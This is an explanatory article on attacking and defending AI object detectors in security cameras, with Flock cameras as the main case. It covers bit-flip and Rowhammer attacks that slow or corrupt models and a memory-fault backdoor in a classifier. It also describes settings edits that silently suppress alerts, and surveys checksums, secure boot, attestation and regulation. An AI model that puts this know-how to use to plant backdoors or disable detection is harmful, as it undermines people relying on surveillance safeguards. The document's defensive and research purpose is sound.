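Bit flips can also flood NMS. *Bit Flip Induced Latency Attacks in Object Detection* changed the weights of four older YOLO models so that they reported objects in empty parts of the picture. These are the results on COCO:

| Model | Flips | Candidates per image | Average latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 31 | 125 → 38,457 | 3.5 → 71.6 ms (20.4 times) |
| YOLOv4 | 26 | 81 → 39,881 | 1.6 → 6.4 ms (4 times) |
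| YOLOv5 | 31 | 551 → 29,865 | 1.5 → 20.4 ms (13.6 times) |
| YOLOv7 | 27 | 131 → 10,728 | 2.1 → 69.0 ms (32.8 times) |

The number of candidates doesn't explain these delays. YOLOv4 had the most candidates and the shortest delay, while YOLOv7 had the fewest and one of the longest. Differences in the models' software may be responsible, so the results are a poor guide to the delay on a particular camera.

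Unlike an altered picture, changed weights affect every frame until someone restores them. The attack also seems to transfer better to other models. A pattern of 50 to 70 flips based on analysing YOLOv3 made various YOLO models 2 to 13 times slower without further optimisation. But the team changed the weights in software and left the practical side of the attack to future work.

### How stored bits change

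The simplest way to change a weight is to overwrite it in the model file or in the memory that holds the running model. An intruder with enough control over the device to do this could also replace the whole model.

Memory faults can let an attacker alter a model's weights without write permission. Memory chips store bits as electric charge in rows of tiny cells. Reading one row many times in quick succession can drain charge from neighbouring rows until some of their bits flip, an effect known as Rowhammer. Chips have become more sensitive to it. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites earlier measurements in which flipping bits took 139,000 accesses on an older type of memory and 4,800 on a low-power type common in small devices.

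Lin and colleagues produced eight bit flips in the memory of an Nvidia A6000 workstation card. A single flip cut the accuracy of five image classifiers by 56% to 80%. The attack requires running a program on the same card as the victim's model, with error correction switched off.

Two experiments on desktop computers in 2026 overcame some of the earlier obstacles. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that caused severe damage without reading the weights or using any test data, though the attacker still needed to know the model's design. The median attack cut one classifier's accuracy from 96.1% to 21.6%, and left a small model that checks whether a picture contains a person at 52.8%, close to guessing. Both models stored most of their weights as 8-bit numbers, a format that small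 devices often use and that earlier researchers had regarded as some protection against random flips. Keeping a model's weights secret, or updating them often, now looks like a weak defence.

In *ROBBIN*, Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) used memory faults to plant a backdoor in a running classifier. On three different memory modules, the trigger worked about 90% of the time while accuracy on normal pictures stayed above 83%. The faults account for only part of this success rate. On one model, the trigger pattern alone fooled the unaltered classifier in 49% to 62% of cases, depending on the number format.

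None of these teams tested a camera or an object detector. Rowhammer requires the attacker's program to use the same memory as the model, but many cameras run only their maker's software. An intruder who can run programs on such a camera will often have easier ways to attack it. The threat is more realistic on a shared server that analyses video for several customers, or on a camera that accepts apps from other companies.

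### Checking the weights

A checksum is a number calculated from stored data and compared with a value recorded earlier. For example, the nine weights of the Sobel filter add up to 0. If the upper 2 becomes −2, the sum becomes −4 and the check detects the change. If the lower −2 also becomes 2, the sum returns to 0 and the check misses both changes. A cryptographic hash is much harder to defeat, because any change to the data produces a completely different value.

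The check has to cover the copy of the model running in memory. The attack by Roy and colleagues left the stored file unchanged, so inspecting that file would have found nothing. Reloading the model removes the flipped bits but also destroys the evidence. At 30 frames per second, a camera that checked its memory every ten seconds could process 300 frames with a changed model before detecting the change. The recorded value also needs protection, because an intruder who can rewrite it can make any model pass the check.

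Abumandour and colleagues found that most published defences protect only the weights, not the biases, which are constants that the network adds to its features. Bit flips in the biases can do as much damage as those in the weights.

Checking or correcting only the most critical bits saves time and memory. Galil and colleagues tested this against an older attack and measured the share of accuracy that each classifier lost, averaged over one to ten flips:

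| Classifier | No protection | About 0.001% of weights protected | About 1% protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 89% | 59% | 0% |
| ResNet-50 | 94% | 39% | 1% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 100% | 100% | 44% |
| ViT-B/16 | 82% | 41% | 0% |

The paper describes 1% as enough to stop the attack on every model, but MobileNet-V2, the smallest of the four and the closest to what a camera might run, still lost 44% of its accuracy.

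Other defences add a second, smaller model to check the answers, or decoy weights that attract an attacker's bit flips. Yan, Qiu and Zhang (2025) report in *ObfusBFA* that one checker model adds 9.1% to computation and one decoy method adds 9.7% to running time. In tests by Abumandour and colleagues, a checker model disagreed with the main model on more than 96% of inputs after an attack that hit both. The checker could not recover the right answers, but such a large rise in disagreement would be a good reason to reload the weights.

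A camera can also run its model on a few stored pictures at regular intervals and compare the results with a record made when the model was known to be sound. If the model has always found a dog in the doorway picture with a score of 0.90 and now finds a bird, something has changed. Comparing raw logits is more sensitive than comparing boxes, because a damaged model may still find a dog that is easy to detect.

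Stored pictures are unlikely to reveal a backdoor, because they would have to contain the trigger. A hash check won't reveal it either if the poisoning happened before the maker recorded the correct hash, because the check only confirms that the camera is running the model the maker shipped, which already contained the backdoor.

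## Firmware, updates and the path to an alert

A camera can run exactly the model its maker trained and still fail to report an intruder, because the model only supplies boxes, class numbers and scores. Other software controls which frames reach the model, how its output is interpreted and whether anyone receives an alert. Much of that software depends on settings an administrator can edit.

### What the camera stores and runs

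When the power comes on, a small program called the bootloader starts the operating system, often a version of Linux or Android. The operating system starts the video service and the detection program, which loads the model file and its settings.

| Part | Normal job | Harmful change | Effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootloader | Starts the operating system | Starts software the maker never approved | Exposes every part below |
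| Operating system | Runs programs and controls files | Gives an intruder full control | Any result can be rewritten |
| Video service | Passes frames to the detector | Substitutes old footage | Correct detections of the wrong scene |
| Model file | Holds the network and its weights | Replaced model | Any error trained into the new model |
| Class list | Turns class numbers into names | Two names swapped | A person appears in the log as a dog |
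| Confidence threshold | Discards weak detections | Raised | People with low scores disappear |
| Zones and timing rules | Decide which detections matter | Part of the zone removed | The camera detects a person but raises no alert |
| Link to the server | Delivers alerts and pictures | Blocked or filtered | A correct alert never arrives |

Suppose a person walks through the doorway at night and the detector returns the box (280, 120, 360, 400) with a score of 0.62. The person's feet are at row 400. The threshold is 0.25, the owner's zone covers rows 350 to 640, and the camera should raise an alert after two seconds. Any one of these edits would prevent it:

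- Raising the threshold to 0.70 discards the box.
- Swapping two names in the class list turns the person into a "dog". In Ultralytics' numbering of the COCO classes, 0 is a person and 16 is a dog.
- Moving the top of the zone from row 350 to row 420 leaves the feet outside it.
- Raising the minimum time from two seconds to 20 excludes anyone who crosses the view in ten.

The network's output is the same in all four cases, and so is its AP, which doesn't depend on the camera's threshold, zones or timing rules. Only a tester who used the camera's own class list would notice the swapped names. The accuracy test would also miss a video service that replays an empty doorstep, or a program that blocks outgoing alerts.

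A raised threshold may be the hardest of these changes to spot. If the threshold is now 0.70, an owner who tests the camera by walking past it at noon and scores 0.85 still gets an alert, but a person who scores 0.62 at night doesn't trigger one. A better check is to walk the whole route in poor light, confirm that the alert arrives, and compare the settings with a saved copy.

People with legitimate access can also make these changes. An installer may raise the threshold to stop false alarms, or draw a privacy mask over a neighbour's window that also blanks out the gate. Kalbo and colleagues count authorised users among the threats, since a security officer or support technician may already have the necessary permissions. Their 2019 survey also found more than a million surveillance cameras that outsiders could reach from the internet, and about 90% of the exposed devices had no encrypted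 login page.

### Inside a Flock camera

Flock Safety's roadside cameras are unusually well documented, partly because people have repeatedly taken them apart. They run modified Android on a processor like those in mid-range phones. The Blaze's *Vandals got hold of a Flock camera* (2026) describes about 20 apps that detect motion, take pictures, upload data and install updates. When something moves into view, the camera takes roughly 28 to 100 photographs and crops them to the parts that look important. It sends the results over the mobile network to Flock's servers, which appear to read the plates.

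Altered camera software could skip a car, crop the wrong area or send an old picture, but it could not directly set the plate number, which comes from the server. The camera does detect people itself. It logs where a person appears in the frame and a confidence score for the detection, according to Digital Trends' *Hackers tore down a Flock camera*.

The path to an alert can also fail without an attacker. One camera's logs, covering about 21 days, contained some 27,000 "no space left on device" errors, which occurred when the software tried to save full-resolution images. The software also checks every two minutes that the camera is still running, but that kind of check would pass even with a raised threshold or a missing zone.

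### The records of 2025

Three entries in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, describe weaknesses in Flock's devices. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, republishes them with severity scores out of 10:

- INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59404* (2025) covers an AI compute box that shipped with its bootloader unlocked. Someone could bypass the start-up check and modify the stored software directly. The score is 7.5, or high.
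- INCIBE's *CVE-2025-47822* (2025) covers plate readers with firmware up to version 2.2, whose on-chip debug interface had poor access control. The score is 6.4, or medium.
- INCIBE's *CVE-2025-47824* (2025) covers code stored unencrypted on the same plate readers. The score is 2.0, or low.

The unlocked bootloader matters most for detections because it would let someone with physical access to the device replace the model, the class list or the program that applies the threshold. Unencrypted code makes the software easier to study but does no damage by itself.

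These entries came from research by Jon Gaines, an independent researcher who bought Flock devices second-hand. His paper *Examining the Security Posture of an Anti-Crime Ecosystem* (2025) counts 45 vulnerabilities across gunshot detectors, plate readers and compute boxes, 22 of which had CVE numbers. Jalopnik's *How Easy Is It To Hack Flock Cameras?* reports that Gaines could install any software on a camera after less than 30 seconds of physical access.

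Flock accepted the findings but disputed their importance. Its *Gunshot Detection and License Plate Reader Security Alert* (Flock Safety, 2025), published in May, also lists fixed passwords and connection details built into the software. Flock called the severity low because an attacker would need to reach the device, usually high on a pole, and know how to debug it. The company saw no need to fix cameras already in service, but promised updates over the network and better factory settings for new ones. In November, Flock Safety (2025) repeated that an attacker would need physical access and said customers did not have to do anything.

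Physical access is a real obstacle, since an attacker has to target each camera separately. But "low" is hard to reconcile with the public record. GCVE's *CVE-2025-47822* includes an assessment of the debug interface by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. CISA lists no known exploitation and says the attack can't be automated, but rates the technical impact as "total".

### Live feeds without a password

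Late in 2025, the YouTuber Benn Jordan and Gaines found Condor cameras, a Flock model that turns and zooms to follow people, that anyone could access over the internet. For 404 Media's *Flock Exposed Its AI-Powered Cameras to the Internet. We Tracked Ourselves*, a reporter stood under one in Bakersfield, California, and watched himself live on his phone. At least 60 cameras and their administrator panels were exposed. According to the article, anyone could download 30 days of video, change settings and run diagnostics.

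In PetaPixel's *Big Brother Left the Door Open* (2025), Flock describes a limited misconfiguration that it had already corrected. WPTV's *Flock Safety exposed live police camera feeds in internet data breach* quotes a company email that links the problem to units used for testing with mobile carriers. The article also reports that outsiders could delete video.

Flock's security chief gave a different account of the risk in *Flock Safety Cybersecurity* (Castaldo, 2026). He wrote that a carrier had moved a small number of cameras from a private network to the public one, which exposed an interface meant for technicians, but that nobody could use it to control a camera or to delete or modify recorded video. Flock now requires a username and password for the interface and has added a system to detect similar network changes.

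The reports and the company's account still differ on whether outsiders could change anything. If the exposed settings included zones or thresholds, a stranger could have stopped alerts from anywhere. Nobody has shown that this happened. The demonstrations involved only watching video, which is serious for the people on camera but does not affect detection.

### A stolen camera and a stored key

In September 2026, a group called stegan0gram took down a working Flock camera and copied nearly all its data. *Hackers Stole Flock's Camera Software* (Cox, 2026) reports that an encryption key stored on the device unlocked videos of thousands of vehicle detections, but much of the most sensitive storage stayed encrypted. *Why just destroy them* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the key was in an unencrypted part of the storage.

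This undermines two of Flock's earlier arguments. Flock said in its May 2025 alert that someone who reached a camera still couldn't get footage, because the device kept it only briefly. Castaldo had also argued that Gaines's camera was a poor example because it had never been in service and had missed its automatic updates. That was a fair criticism of the earlier research, but the stegan0gram camera had been mounted above a road, and its logs recorded about 50,200 passing vehicles.

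The copy also included the detection models. When WIRED ran them on test footage, the models detected a person in a selfie. Anyone with those files has white-box access to the detectors that Flock uses on that camera. Someone designing a vehicle wrap could optimise it on the real model instead of an open-source substitute, so software stolen from one camera could help people fool many others by changing what those cameras see.

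Six days after the theft became public, Flock published results from the security company Bishop Fox, which had tested Flock's devices and software between January and March. *Flock Security Testing 2026* (Castaldo, 2026) lists 36 issues, of which Flock had fixed 24 and had the fixes independently confirmed. The fixed issues include both rated critical and all seven rated high. The severity breakdown covers only 28 issues, so the other eight are probably minor risks that Flock chose to monitor.

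The fixes added secure boot to older plate readers. One medium-severity finding remains open because the first-generation cameras run Android 8.1, which no longer gets security updates from Google. Flock chose not to replace the hardware and writes its own patches, so the cameras' security depends on Flock spotting each relevant flaw.

Attackers can also get into the system through Flock's servers. *Wyden, Krishnamoorthi Urge FTC to Investigate Surveillance Tech Company*, published by Senator Ron Wyden's office in November 2025, reported that thieves had stolen the logins of 35 Flock customer accounts. Flock did not then require a second login step, such as a code sent to a phone. Jalopnik says that 3% of Flock's police customers had declined to use one and that Flock made it mandatory in August 2026. If a stolen account can edit the list of wanted plates, the thief could suppress an alert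 or create a false one without touching a camera.

Nobody has publicly shown altered detections on a Flock camera in service. Gaines demonstrated control of second-hand cameras, and such control would clearly be enough to alter detections, but the evidence so far concerns access and privacy.

### Secure boot and signed models

Secure boot relies on digital signatures. The maker calculates a hash of each program and signs the hash with a private key that never leaves the company. The camera holds the matching public key, ideally in a part of the chip that nobody can rewrite. At start-up, the chip checks the bootloader's signature, the bootloader checks the operating system's, and so on. If one byte of the operating system has changed, its hash no longer matches the signed one and the camera does not start it.

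An unlocked bootloader breaks this chain near the beginning, so the later checks offer little protection. Even an unbroken chain accepts signed software that contains a flaw, and an intruder who exploits the flaw after start-up can change the running programs. Secure boot also covers only the files in the chain. If the model is stored separately so that the maker can update it easily, the detection program has to check the model's signature each time it loads the file.

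Thresholds and zones are harder to protect this way because each owner chooses different values, so the maker can't sign them in advance. The camera can require a login for every change and record who made it, but a thief who logs in with the owner's password will be recorded as the owner.

Signed updates stop an attacker from installing their own firmware or model over the network. They don't help if the attacker steals the signing key or the maker signs a model that already contains a backdoor.

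An old update can be dangerous too. If version 5 of the firmware has a serious flaw that version 7 fixes, an attacker could reinstall version 5, which still has a valid signature, and use the flaw. Rollback protection stores the lowest acceptable version in a counter that can only go up. Once the counter reaches 7, the camera rejects version 5. The maker has to remember to raise the counter, and the model needs its own counter, or someone could bring back an older model that is easier to fool.

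### Asking the camera to prove what it runs

Remote attestation lets a server check a camera's software from a distance. A protected chip keeps a running value and updates it before each program starts:

new value = hash(old value joined to the hash of the next program)

Changing any of the programs, or the order in which they start, changes the final value. The server sends a new random number, and the chip signs it together with the final value, so an intruder can't replay an earlier valid response. If the final value differs from the expected one, the server can treat the camera's alerts as untrustworthy.

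The same calculation can include the class list, the thresholds and the zones. This would catch the four edits in the doorway example if the server keeps an up-to-date record of the approved settings. That record takes work to maintain when owners adjust their cameras, and many systems probably leave settings out for that reason.

Attestation normally covers what the camera loaded, so it can miss later changes to the weights in memory. It also can't detect a cloth over the lens or an adversarial patch in the scene, because the approved software is still running as designed.

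### Encryption, signed video and missing alerts

Encrypted storage protects a stolen camera's pictures only if the key is harder to get than the data. In the stegan0gram case, the camera stored a key alongside the data it unlocked. Castaldo says that secure boot solves the problem of thieves extracting images from older cameras. It can help, because a chip can withhold a key from unapproved software, but it doesn't protect a key that anyone can read straight from the storage. Encryption also doesn't protect against an intruder on a running camera, where the software has already unlocked the data.

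Encrypting the video link stops others on the network from viewing or replacing the stream if both ends verify each other's identity. Kalbo and colleagues note that surveillance servers often accept certificates that no trusted authority has signed, so an attacker could impersonate one end of the link. An observer may also infer something about the footage from the amount of encrypted data, because movement in the scene makes compressed video larger.

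With signed video, the camera signs hashes of the frames as it records them. Anyone with the public key can then detect an edited or replaced frame. But the camera signs whatever the video service supplies, including old footage that an intruder inserts before the signing step. The signature covers the detector's decision only if the camera also signs the boxes, labels and scores.

Alerts need numbers as well as signatures, since a deleted message has no signature to check. If the server receives alerts 41, 42 and 44, number 43 is missing. If someone deletes the most recent alert, the gap appears only when the next one arrives, so the camera should also send its latest number at regular intervals. Signatures and numbers can't reveal an alert that the camera never created because its zone was wrong. Finding that error requires reviewing the recorded video or doing a test walk.

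### What the law requires

The broadest rules are in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers most products that contain software and connect to a network or another device. It entered into force on 10 December 2024 but applies in stages. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product.

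The main duties start on 11 December 2027. New products must then ship without known exploitable vulnerabilities and receive security updates, normally for at least five years. They must also protect programs, commands and configuration from unauthorised changes, and be able to record security-related activity. Thresholds and zones are part of a camera's configuration, so that protection should cover them. The Act specifies results and lets the maker choose the technique, so it doesn't require secure boot or remote attestation by name. Home security cameras are on its list of "important" products, which face stricter checks before sale.

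Since 1 August 2025, EU radio equipment rules have required internet-connected wireless devices to protect networks and personal data. These rules don't cover cameras that connect only by cable. In the UK, a law in force since 29 April 2024 bans universal default passwords on consumer devices. It also requires makers to provide a contact for reporting vulnerabilities and to state how long they will provide security updates, but it sets no minimum period.

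The European standard for consumer devices, ETSI EN 303 645, requires devices to verify updates that arrive over a network, but only recommends secure boot. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, so a buyer can't assume that a camera on sale today has secure boot.

In the United States, where Flock's cameras operate, California has required "reasonable" security features in connected devices since January 2020. The law gives an example of reasonable password security, but it doesn't mention unlocked bootloaders or settings that stop a camera from raising an alert.
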